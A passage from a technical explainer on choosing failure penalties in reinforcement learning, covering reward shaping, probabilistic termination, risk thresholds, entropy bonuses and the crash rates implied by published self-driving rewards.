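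The worst viable states are worth roughly −4.5 under this reward, close to the −5 that a satellite would get by receiving −2 per step forever. The penalty has to make even the best unviable state worse than these states. A penalty six or seven steps away is discounted to 4.7 or 2.8 per cent of its size, so it must be between about 96 and 161 to outweigh a loss of 4.5. The calculated figure of 136 falls in this range. The warehouse robot's −1 per step is the same kind of negative reward as the satellite's −2.

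Costs also make it harder to identify the viable states from the value function. With the first three rewards, a cut-off of 0 separates viable from unviable states once the penalty is large enough. With the fourth, the cut-off has to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, and a cut-off of 0 identifies only some of the viable states.

With both the position reward and the speed cost, the highest values were still centred on the target. The problem appears near the edge of the kernel, so a designer who checked only that the values were highest at the target would have missed it.

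### Guidance that leaves the threshold unchanged

Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, guides an agent without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these extra rewards over an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends N steps later in s_N. The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state on arrival and loses it on departure. After discounting, the two amounts are equal and cancel, which leaves

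shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, because the agent has not yet acted. The other term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse, that an extra reward which depends only on the transition and preserves the optimal policies in every possible task must have this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

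Potential-based shaping is useful with failure penalties because it doesn't change the smallest sufficient penalty. Suppose the designer replaces the satellite's position reward with a shaping reward, based on a potential of 1 between heights 9 and 11 and 0 elsewhere, and adds it to the bare reward for success. A satellite that passes through the band gains 0.6 on entering and loses 1 on leaving a step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.6, so the satellite gains nothing by passing through.

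The general bounds do not always reflect this advantage. Thomas and colleagues' bound depends on the highest and lowest rewards, and shaping can widen that range. A designer who applies the formula to the shaped rewards may therefore get a larger penalty than necessary, and should use the original rewards instead.

### When shaping rewards an agent for failing

When an episode ends in failure, no later step subtracts the potential the agent gained by reaching the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential of the final state therefore has to be zero. Otherwise γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the return, and its size depends on the state where the episode ended.

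In an example from Grześ, one terminal state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. The agent should prefer the first, but with shaping it prefers the second whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

The same error can cancel a failure penalty. Suppose the warehouse robot receives −1 per step, with no discounting, and its failure penalty is 25, above the threshold of 18. The designer adds a potential that starts at zero and rises by 5 each time the robot's straight-line distance to the dock falls by one step's length. The ledge lies on the straight line from the starting point to the dock, so the potential is 5 after one step and 10 when the robot goes over the edge. The designer sets the potential to zero at the dock but forgets to do so for a fall.

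| Shaping | Return from docking | Return from driving off the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −27 |
| Potential of 0 at both endings | −20 | −27 |
| Potential of 0 at the dock and 10 after a fall | −20 | −17 |

The two steps to the ledge bring extra rewards of +5 and −5 with the correct rule, but +5 and +5 with the mistake. The mistake raises the penalty threshold from 18 to 28, so the robot's best plan is to drive off the ledge. In general, a potential left on a failure state reduces the effective penalty from p to p − γΦ, where Φ is that state's potential.

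The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last step removes the shaping reward the agent gained before it. Setting the last shaping reward itself to zero, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, does not solve the problem, because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state instead.

A correct implementation can look wrong in a log of rewards. If the potential is −5 for each step of distance to the dock, and the robot starts 10 steps away in a straight line, the potential just before the fall, at 9 steps away, is −45. Resetting it to zero adds 45 to the reward on the failing step, so the robot receives +19 when it falls, even after the penalty. But the potential adds 50 over the whole episode whether the robot docks or falls, so docking remains better by 7.

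*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that ending an episode at a time limit introduces the same bias, because the last state reached depends on the policy. If the algorithm counts no reward after the cutoff, the designer should set the last state's potential to zero. If the algorithm adds an estimate of future shaped rewards, as it should when the task could have continued, the designer should keep the potential, because the estimate already includes its later loss.

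According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms that lack these guarantees and can change the optimal policy. Like the satellite's position reward, such terms can also change the penalty required.

### How probabilistic termination weakens penalties

The way an algorithm ends episodes can also change the effect of a penalty. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, to respect more than 60 limits on its joints, contacts and movements. When they tried ending the episode at every violation, the robot earned no reward in their comparison. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, instead gives each step a probability δ of ending the episode that grows with the severity of the worst violation. The maximum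 probability rises from 5 to 25 per cent during training for most limits, but is 100 per cent for limits the robot should never break, such as the ban on hitting the ground with its body.

The simulation continues after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. If the robot's return from this step onward would have been G, the violation reduces it by δG, to (1 − δ)G. This is a partial version of the implicit penalty for ending an episode, and it deters violations only if G is positive.

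Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use this method to train a simulated robot dog with an arm under lunar gravity. They point out that the multiplication shrinks negative reward terms along with positive ones. For example, a robot that exceeds its torque limits usually also uses a lot of power, so the method reduces the penalty for power use when the robot is using the most. At δ = 1, that penalty disappears, however much power the robot uses.

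The total return determines whether this makes a violation worthwhile. Suppose a robot receives the same rewards on every step forever, with γ = 0.99, and violates a limit once with δ = 0.25:

| Task reward per step | Power cost per step | Return without the violation | Return with the violation | Effect of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 150 | loses 50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50 | 37.5 | loses 12.5 |
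| 1 | 1.5 | −50 | −37.5 | gains 12.5 |

In the second row, the power cost reduces the deterrent to a quarter of its former size, but the agent still gets less reward by violating the limit than by respecting it. In the third row, the agent gets more reward by violating the limit.

A failure penalty can have the same problem. If the designer subtracts p on the step when the robot falls, and a fall has δ = 1, the algorithm multiplies the penalty by zero. The penalty has an effect only if the designer subtracts it after the multiplication.

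Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recommend rewriting every negative term as a bounded positive reward. For example, they replace the penalty for power use with a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), where P is the power and μ is a constant. The exponential is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 when P = μ, and close to 0 when P is much larger than μ. Because no term is ever negative, a violation can never increase the return by shrinking the reward.

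An agent can gain by cutting off its future rewards if they are negative, and keeping the total reward from ever being negative prevents this. Later work says that the original method did not address the problem, but Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed a non-negative total and noted that adding a large enough constant achieves it. Making each reward term non-negative guarantees the same result without a search for the right constant. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same termination method, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero. This also guarantees a non-negative total, but it can erase most of a failure penalty. For example, if a robot earns 1 on the step when it falls, penalties of 10 and 1,000 both leave it with a reward of 0.

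Bounded rewards barely distinguish bad behaviour from very bad behaviour. Doubling the power from 3μ to 6μ lowers the exponential term by only about 0.05, whereas a penalty proportional to power would double. Positive rewards can discourage an agent from finishing a task, as with the warehouse robot that drives in circles. This should not affect the lunar robot, because its episodes last a fixed 10 seconds.

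The argument for rewriting the terms is based on the formula. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues compared robots trained with and without certain limits, but they did not compare ordinary costs with the rewritten ones, so we don't know how much rewriting the terms improves a trained robot.

### Checking the penalty after a change

Almost any reward term can affect what an agent earns on the way to failure or what it earns by staying safe. A designer who adds or changes a term should check the penalty again, even if the term has nothing to do with safety. The only exceptions are changes that cannot make a sufficient penalty too small, such as adding benign terms, adding potential-based shaping whose potential is zero at every ending, or multiplying the whole reward, including the penalty, by a positive number.

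Suppose the reward function subtracts an extra c on every step until the agent fails. Failing then avoids all later deductions, which have a discounted total of c/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. The threshold therefore rises by that amount, which is 100c at γ = 0.99.

The walking robot from the previous section, which needed no penalty, shows how suddenly this can matter. The table shows what happens when the designer adds a cost for energy that applies on every step:

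| Energy cost per step | Value of staying upright, at worst | Value of falling, at best, before the penalty | Penalty sufficient to prevent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 48 | none |
| 1 | 127 | 38 | none |
| 2 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| 3 | −73 | 19 | 102 |

A designer who tested costs of 0 and 1 would find that the robot needs no failure penalty at either, and might not expect it to need a penalty of 102 at a cost of 3.

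In a task that ends when the agent succeeds, failing avoids only the negative rewards the agent would have received before succeeding. For the warehouse robot, failing avoids 18 steps, so subtracting 0.5 per step for energy use raises the threshold from 18 to 27, and a failure penalty of 20 is no longer large enough. Adding a bonus of 10 for docking instead lowers the threshold from 18 to 8.

Designers often don't know the values needed for such a calculation, but they can write two short runs by hand from the same difficult starting point and compare their returns under the new reward. One run fails with the highest return they can manage, and the other stays safe. If the failing run scores higher, the optimal policy may well fail too, unless a better safe run exists. Even if the safe run scores higher, the penalty may still be too small, because a trained agent may find a way to fail with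 a higher return.

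## Failure penalties when outcomes are random

In a deterministic task, a plan that leads to failure always incurs the penalty. If outcomes are random, a plan may fail only occasionally, so its expected return falls by only a fraction of the penalty. The penalty therefore has to be larger, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

### A short cut past the ledge

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short cut that passes the ledge and reaches the dock in 8 steps. The floor is slippery near the end, and 5 per cent of the time the robot slides over the ledge on the last step instead of docking. The ordinary route still takes 20 steps and is completely safe, and the robot can still drive straight off the ledge in 2 steps. As before, each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting.

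| Plan | Return before the penalty | Chance of a fall | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the ledge | −2 | 100% | −2 − p |
| Take the short cut | −8 | 5% | −8 − 0.05p |
| Take the safe route | −20 | 0% | −20 |

Driving off the ledge is best if p is below about 6.3. The short cut is best if p is between 6.3 and 240, and the safe route is best if p is above 240.

A designer who didn't know about the shortcut would calculate a threshold of 18, and might choose a penalty of 25 to leave a margin. The robot would then no longer drive off the ledge deliberately, but it would fall by accident on one delivery in 20.

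Making the short cut less dangerous raises the penalty needed to make the robot avoid it. If the robot slips only 1 per cent of the time, the short cut still saves 12 steps, but the robot incurs the penalty a fifth as often. The penalty at which the safe route becomes better therefore rises from 240 to 1,200. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is 12,000.

### The return gained, divided by the added risk

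The same calculation works for any two policies. Let A be the riskier policy and B the safer one. Their expected returns before the penalty are G_A and G_B, and their probabilities of failure are q_A and q_B. With the penalty, A is worth G_A − p·q_A and B is worth G_B − p·q_B, so B is better when

p > (G_A − G_B) / (q_A − q_B).

The penalty must exceed the return gained by taking the risk, divided by the extra probability of failure. For the short cut, this threshold is 12/0.05 = 240. In a deterministic task the extra probability is 1, so the original threshold was the 18 steps of work that the robot avoided.

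The risks of the two routes affect the threshold only through their difference. If the robot also fell on 1 per cent of its trips along the safe route, the added risk of the short cut would be 4 percentage points and the threshold would be 300. Above that threshold, the robot would take the safe route but still incur the penalty occasionally, so raising p further would lower its expected return without changing its behaviour.

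The return gained by taking a risk also depends on what the agent loses by failing. A bonus of 100 for docking adds 100 to the return of the safe route and an average of 95 to that of the short cut. This reduces the short cut's advantage from 12 to 7 and the penalty threshold from 240 to 140. The robot takes the safe route whenever the bonus and the penalty add up to more than 240.

With discounting, a later failure counts for less, so each probability in the formula becomes the average of γ^t over all runs, where t is the number of steps before the penalty and a run without a failure counts as 0.

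To find the threshold for a whole task, a designer would compare the safest policy with every riskier one and take the largest result. A policy that rarely fails often determines the threshold, because its added risk is so small.

Sometimes a risky plan's only advantage is that it fails quickly. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) gives an example with costs instead of rewards. A safe plan always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. A risky plan reaches it 40 per cent of the time, at a cost of 25, and otherwise gets stuck at a cost of 5. The risky plan costs more when it succeeds, but its average cost before any penalty is only 13 because most runs end early. A penalty of 10 for getting stuck raises that average to 19, which is still below 20. By the rule above, the penalty must exceed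 (20 − 13)/0.6, or about 11.7, for the safe plan to have the lower average cost.

### Why no penalty is large enough for every task

For any one task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty exists. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) prove this in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* for planning tasks with dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy reaches the goal with the highest possible probability. One way to see why is that such a task has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the added risk of a less safe policy can't be arbitrarily small, and the largest ratio of return gained to added risk is finite.

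Below the threshold, the penalty alone is a poor predictor of how often the agent will fail. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an optimal policy may fail half the time or never.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the task. A penalty of 500 was enough in all 21 benchmark problems they tried. Raising it to 500 million changed the planning time by a factor of at most 1.5. But their planner is given the probability of every outcome in advance, which a learning agent isn't.

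The theorem also claims that, among equally safe policies, the optimal ones above the threshold are those with the lowest average cost over successful runs. This isn't true in general, because with a finite penalty the cost of failed runs still counts toward the expected cost. Suppose policies A and B each succeed half the time. A costs 10 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, while B costs 9 and 5. With a failure penalty of D, A's expected cost is 5.5 + D/2 and B's is 7 + D/2, so A is better at every penalty even though B costs less when it succeeds.

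No single penalty is enough for all tasks, however. With a penalty of p, a short cut that saves 12 steps is still worth taking if the risk of a fall is below 12/p. If p is one million, the robot would still take a short cut on which it falls once in 100,000 deliveries. Risks this small are hard to measure, so a designer may not know how large the penalty needs to be. Even a robot with a 1 per cent risk of falling on each delivery has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 deliveries without a fall.

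A single task may also have no sufficient penalty if the agent can always make itself slightly safer. Suppose the short cut is the only way to the dock, but the robot can add steps to stay further from the ledge, and each extra step halves the risk. The first extra step lowers the risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent, so it is worth taking if p is above 40. The next three are worth taking if p is above 80, 160 and 320 respectively. With a penalty of 240, the robot takes three extra steps and falls on 0.6 per cent of deliveries. With a penalty of 2,400, it takes six and falls on 0.08 per cent. Larger penalties lead to wider margins, but none can produce a safest policy, because one more step would always reduce the risk further.

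Even where a sufficient penalty exists, it may be larger than the designer wants, because above the threshold the agent will give up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. Roche and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners that put safety strictly first often rejected highly efficient policies for negligible gains in safety. Their own method instead lets the operator set a minimum probability of success.

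### The Minmax penalty

A designer can turn the rule into a general bound by combining the largest possible gain with the smallest possible added risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues do this in *ROSARL*, the source of the earlier bound for undiscounted tasks that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. Their target is the Minmax penalty, which they define as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's other rewards. A safe policy here minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so it may still fail sometimes.

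The bound depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish an episode. The controllability C is the smallest difference between policies in the probability of ending safely. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be below

−(r_max − r_min)·D/C.

When nothing is random, C is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

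The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal policy is less safe than it could be. Some safer policy must then have a failure probability that is lower by at least C. Apart from the penalty, the less safe policy earns at most r_max on each of D steps and the safer policy earns at least r_min, so the less safe policy can earn at most (r_max − r_min)·D more than the safer one. If the penalty multiplied by C is larger than this, the safer policy has the higher return, which contradicts the assumption that the less safe policy is optimal.

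This argument works only if r_max is at least 0 and r_min is at most 0, because many episodes are shorter than D and the reward is 0 after an episode ends. The warehouse robot receives −1 on every step. If both r_max and r_min were −1, the formula would give a penalty of 0, which is wrong. Instead, r_max is 0, so r_max − r_min is 1.

If the robot's three plans are the only ones available, D is 20 and C is 0.05. The formula then gives a penalty of 400, compared with the 240 actually needed. With a 1 per cent risk, it gives 2,000 instead of 1,200. (The formula sets the whole reward on the failing step, whereas p is subtracted from that reward, but here the two differ by only 1.)

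### A chain with slips

Nangue Tasse and colleagues show the effect of the penalty's size using chain-walk, the four-state chain described earlier. The unsafe state is one step to the left of the start, and the goal is two steps to the right.

Suppose the agent sometimes slips and moves in the opposite direction. The table compares an agent that always heads for the goal with one that heads for the unsafe state from the start, but turns towards the goal if a slip takes it to the middle state. The last two columns give the smallest penalty that is sufficient against all alternatives, under two rewards.

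| Chance of a slip | Failure rate, always heading for the goal | Failure rate, starting towards the unsafe state | Penalty needed if every move costs 1 | Penalty needed if only moves towards the goal cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 11% | 91% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 53% | 71% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 49% | 65% | 67% | 3.9 | 74 |

As slips become more common, the agent has less influence over whether it fails. If every move gives a reward of −1, it also has less influence over how long the episode lasts. The return gained by heading for the unsafe state then shrinks along with the added risk, so the penalty needed stays below 4. If moves to the left give a reward of 0 instead, the agent can still lose less reward by choosing them, even when the added risk is tiny, so the penalty needed rises to 74.

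The formula has to cover every reward between −1 and 0, including these two. With a 49 per cent chance of a slip, it gives a penalty of about 230. At 50 per cent, the agent's choices have no effect on where it ends up, so no penalty can change the failure rate.

### Is the Minmax formula exact?

Controllability, C, has to be defined as the smallest nonzero difference in failure probability between any two policies. If pairs of equally safe policies were included, C would be zero in almost every task, and the formula would divide by zero. In the warehouse, a second safe route of 22 steps would be enough to cause this.

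It also has to exclude randomised policies. A robot that chooses the short cut once in a million deliveries is slightly less safe than one that never does, and choosing it even less often can make the difference arbitrarily small. With both exclusions, C is positive in any task with finitely many states and actions where the choice of policy affects safety. The proof compares a less safe policy with a safer one, and it still works because some deterministic policy is always optimal in these tasks.

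*ROSARL* also claims the converse, that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The warehouse robot is a counterexample if it receives 1 for docking and nothing otherwise. The safe route then returns 1, the short cut returns 0.95 on average and driving off the ledge returns 0. The robot takes the safe route without any penalty, although the formula still gives a penalty of 400.

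A penalty smaller than the formula's can be safe for every possible task reward, so the formula is not exact even for the worst-case reward. Suppose the warehouse also has a winding route that is perfectly safe and takes 100 steps. D rises from 20 to 100 and the formula's penalty rises from 400 to 2,000. But the robot can still take the 20-step route, which returns at least −20 if rewards are between −1 and 0. The short cut returns at most 0 before the penalty, so any penalty above 400 is enough for every such reward.

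In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced their exact formula for the Minmax penalty with a lower and an upper bound. They also stated that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do so efficiently in every task. In the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses the gap between its highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty. The abstract no longer mentions an exact bound, diameter or controllability.

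### When the policy itself is random

Randomness can also come from the agent, as in soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus rewards random behavior. No finite penalty can then rule out a fatal action completely, but Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the agent's behavior as close as the designer likes to that of an agent that cannot take fatal actions.

Both results follow from the agent's best policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where α is the temperature and q is the action's value, including future entropy bonuses. This probability may be tiny, but it is never zero.

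Suppose the warehouse robot is one step from the ledge and has two choices. Driving over the ledge returns −1 − p, and turning towards the dock returns −19. Leaving aside entropy bonuses on later steps, the probability that it drives over the ledge is

1 / (1 + e^((p − 18)/α)).

With a penalty of 18, this is 50 per cent at any temperature. With a penalty of 25, it is 0.09 per cent at a temperature of 1 but 20 per cent at a temperature of 5. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers it to 0.17 per cent at a temperature of 5.

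Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues' proof gives a sufficient penalty for the general case. If δ is the highest acceptable probability for any fatal action, the penalty grows linearly with the temperature and with ln(1/δ). In the robot's case, making the fatal action ten times rarer requires adding only about 2.3α to the penalty. By contrast, the penalty had to be five times larger when the short cut became five times less risky. A larger penalty directly reduces how often the agent picks a fatal action, but the agent can't control how often it slips, so in that case the penalty can only make it take another route.

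The limit δ applies to each choice, and an agent may make thousands in an episode. A robot that drove along the ledge for 1,000 steps, with a 0.17 per cent chance of falling at each step, would fall about 81 per cent of the time. To keep the total risk over those steps near 0.1 per cent, the chance per step must be about one in a million. At a temperature of 5, that requires a penalty of about 87.

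These results assume that the environment is deterministic, so they don't cover an agent with a random policy on a slippery floor.

### How an entropy bonus keeps an agent away from the edge

An entropy bonus makes fatal actions possible during training, but it can make the agent safer afterward if the agent then always takes its most likely action.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues explain the benefit by counting safe actions. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If one of the four leads over a cliff and is unavailable, the agent's maximum entropy falls to ln 3, or about 1.10. The agent therefore loses about 0.29α of bonus on every step it spends next to the cliff. States two steps away also become less attractive, because some moves from there lead to the cliff's edge, and the effect fades with distance.

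They tested this in a grid world with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a target along the right-hand side. Each step outside these areas had a reward of −1. In one version, a fence blocked entry to the cliff. As they raised the temperature, the most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When they removed the −1 and kept only the entropy bonus, an agent starting on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the target.

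In the other version, the researchers replaced the fence with a penalty, which a high enough temperature always overcame. The task's design partly explains why. An agent that enters the cliff stays there forever, and none of its four actions has any effect. It can therefore choose among them uniformly at random, which earns the maximum entropy bonus on every step, and it no longer receives the reward of −1. At this experiment's discount factor of 0.95, the bonus alone is worth 27.7α, which the penalty must help outweigh.

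Random exploration can have a similar effect. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues point to a well-known cliff example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, where the agent sometimes makes a random move. SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including these moves, so the penalty for falling lowers its estimate for a path along the edge, and it learns a path farther from the cliff. Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, which leaves out the risk of a later random move off the cliff, so it learns the shorter path along the edge.

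The researchers also trained agents on two standard tasks without disturbances, then tested them with random disturbances added to their actions. One task was the simulated pendulum described earlier. The other was Hopper, a one-legged robot that fails when its posture leaves a healthy range. The penalty for Hopper was 500 according to the paper's text but 300 according to its list of settings. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. Disturbance sizes are relative to the largest command the agent can give.

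| Temperature | Pendulum, full-size disturbances | Hopper, no disturbances | Hopper, half-size disturbances | Hopper, full-size disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Agents trained at higher temperatures generally coped much better with disturbances, but they earned less reward. The Hopper results varied widely between training runs. Without disturbances, the robot failed more often at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.5 or 0.8. In some high-temperature runs, it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy, a policy that is robust but doesn't do the task.

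Unlike the grid world, both of these tasks end when the agent fails. A failing agent therefore loses all later entropy bonuses, and this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. A penalty that works in such a task may be too small at the same temperature if the episode continues after a failure.

Experiments found a link between entropy and robustness, which the argument about safe actions supports but does not prove. Because of this link, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training when robustness matters.

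## Reading a penalty as a statement of acceptable risk

A designer who knows how often an agent is allowed to fail can calculate the penalty. Conversely, anyone who knows a task's rewards can calculate how much risk of failure they make worthwhile. This is a reason to use an explicit failure penalty rather than a hidden deterrent, such as the future reward an agent loses when an episode ends. An explicit penalty shows which event counts as failure and how much reward the agent loses for it. The designer can also log it separately from the other rewards and change it without rewriting them.

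*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten published rewards for self-driving cars in a standard format. One subtracts 50 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. Another subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. Without training an agent, a reader can see that the first reward penalizes a crash no more than running out of time, and that the second penalizes hitting a pedestrian no more than hitting a parked car.

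Whether a penalty of 50 or 100 is large depends on how much reward the agent can get by driving and how much it gets by staying still.

### The failure rate at which acting stops being worthwhile

Suppose a self-driving car receives a reward of 10 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Ten completed trips and one crash add up to zero, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. This rate is the indifference point, the failure rate at which acting and declining to act have the same expected reward.

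In general, let S be the return for success, F the return for failure and D the return for declining to act. If the agent fails with probability q, acting is worth (1 − q)S + qF on average. Setting this equal to D and solving for q gives

q = (S − D) / (S − F).

For the car, this is 10/110, or one in 11. The formula applies only when F < D < S. If failure scores higher than declining, acting is worthwhile even when failure is certain. If declining scores higher than success, acting is never worthwhile.

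To choose a penalty, a designer starts from an acceptable q. For example, one crash per million kilometres is one crash in 100,000 trips. The other 99,999 trips earn 999,990, so the penalty has to be about one million. Because the car earns 1 per kilometre in this example, the penalty is roughly the number of kilometres it must drive to make up for one crash. A penalty of 100 is ten times the reward for a trip, but it corresponds to about one crash per 100 kilometres.

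This is the earlier rule for comparing a riskier policy with a safer one, with parking as the safer policy. It gives the highest failure rate at which driving is still worthwhile, which may be far above the best policy's failure rate. Suppose the car normally crashes on one trip in 100, but driving more slowly lowers its crash rate to one in 1,000 and its reward for a completed trip to 9.5. With a penalty of 100, fast driving is worth 8.9 on average and slow driving 9.4. The best policy therefore crashes on one trip in 1,000, although driving is better than parking up to a crash rate of about one in 11.

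### What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues applied this method to research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and chose ten for closer study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers behind all ten. A reader could not calculate an indifference point from any of the other nine papers alone.

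Their method has eight checks. Five identify faults: shaping rewards that may change the best policy, an outcome ranking that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, loopholes that trained agents exploit, and missing outcomes. The other three only find warning signs: terms that measure the same outcome twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward. A reader therefore can't easily tell which numbers measure how good or bad an outcome is and which only encourage a way of driving.

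Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions rank outcomes by comparing two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They assumed anyone would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave a higher return to the trip that ends in a crash.

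The table shows five of the nine. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the collision penalty at which the crash and the parked car would score the same.

| Task | Collision penalty | Return from crashing halfway | Return from staying parked | Penalty at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 661.5 |
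| Driving on a highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 683.9 |
| Driving through a town | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 17,000 |
| Driving through a crowd | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | 104 |

The first three tasks all have a collision penalty of 10, which is large compared with the other rewards in one task and negligible in the others. At the intersection, the car gets a reward of 1 only when it gets across, so the penalty is ten times the reward for crossing. On the roundabout, the car gets a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, ten times a second. At 5 metres per second, it makes up for the penalty in about a fifth of a second.

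Only the intersection and crowd tasks passed this check, so Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for those two. At the intersection, success is worth 0.8, and the formula gives one crash in about six attempts. Each attempt covers about 20 metres, so this is one crash every 110 metres. In the crowd task, which comes from a system called LeTS-Drive, success is worth −31 and the indifference point is one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, or about one per kilometre. (The paper prints a return of −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula gives −2,342, which also matches its final result.)

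For comparison, they estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash, by taking the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplying it by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level at or above 0.08 per cent. The LeTS-Drive reward, the most cautious they could assess, still favours driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. The comparison implies that the teenagers drive about 2,000 kilometres between crashes. For the reward to favour driving only if the car crashes no more often than they do, the collision penalty would have to rise from about 2,300 to 4.4 million.

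### How much depends on the assumptions

The LeTS-Drive figure depends heavily on the reward for a parked car. The car loses 1 per second until it arrives, and Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car loses this reward for 120 seconds, the time limit in the original simulation. If parking earned 0 instead, it would score higher than even a successful trip, and the car should never drive. If the parked car lost reward for more than 39 minutes, a crash would score higher than parking. So the same reward function can appear extremely cautious or reckless, depending on how long we assume a parked car keeps losing reward.

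The severity of the crash matters too. The LeTS-Drive penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. The calculation uses the average speed, 1.35 metres per second, which is about walking pace. At 5 metres per second, the penalty would be 25,500 and the indifference point would be about one crash per 11.5 kilometres, still a far shorter distance per crash than the estimate for drunk teenagers.

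The comparison with human drivers is also rough. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, which makes people look safer than they are, and a 40-metre drive through a crowd is unlike an ordinary journey. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly describe simulated cars, one of them in a racing game, so they are not evidence about the cars companies now operate on public roads.

The finding that seven reward functions ranked a crash above parking is more robust. All seven gave the crash a return of at least 174, so the ranking would be the same if parking earned 0. The ranking also doesn't require the car to get halfway. In the town-driving task, the car earns more in its first two seconds at full speed than it loses by crashing.

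These numbers describe the risks that the rewards make worthwhile, which may not be risks the designers would accept. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error, so they may never have considered the crash rate it implied.

### Should penalties be lenient early in training?

A practical argument for low penalties is that an untrained car crashes often. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that parking is better than driving at its current skill, then stop driving and never improve. In the 10-kilometre example, a car that crashes on one trip in five gains by driving only if the penalty is below 40, while a car that crashes on one trip in 100 gains by driving at any penalty below 990.

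Knox and colleagues reply that a better starting policy, or carefully designed shaping, may avoid this problem. They also object to letting the agent's current skill determine the penalty, because the true reward is part of the task's definition and should not change as the agent improves. A penalty that is right for a beginner becomes too small for a more skilled agent, as the figures of 40 and 990 show.

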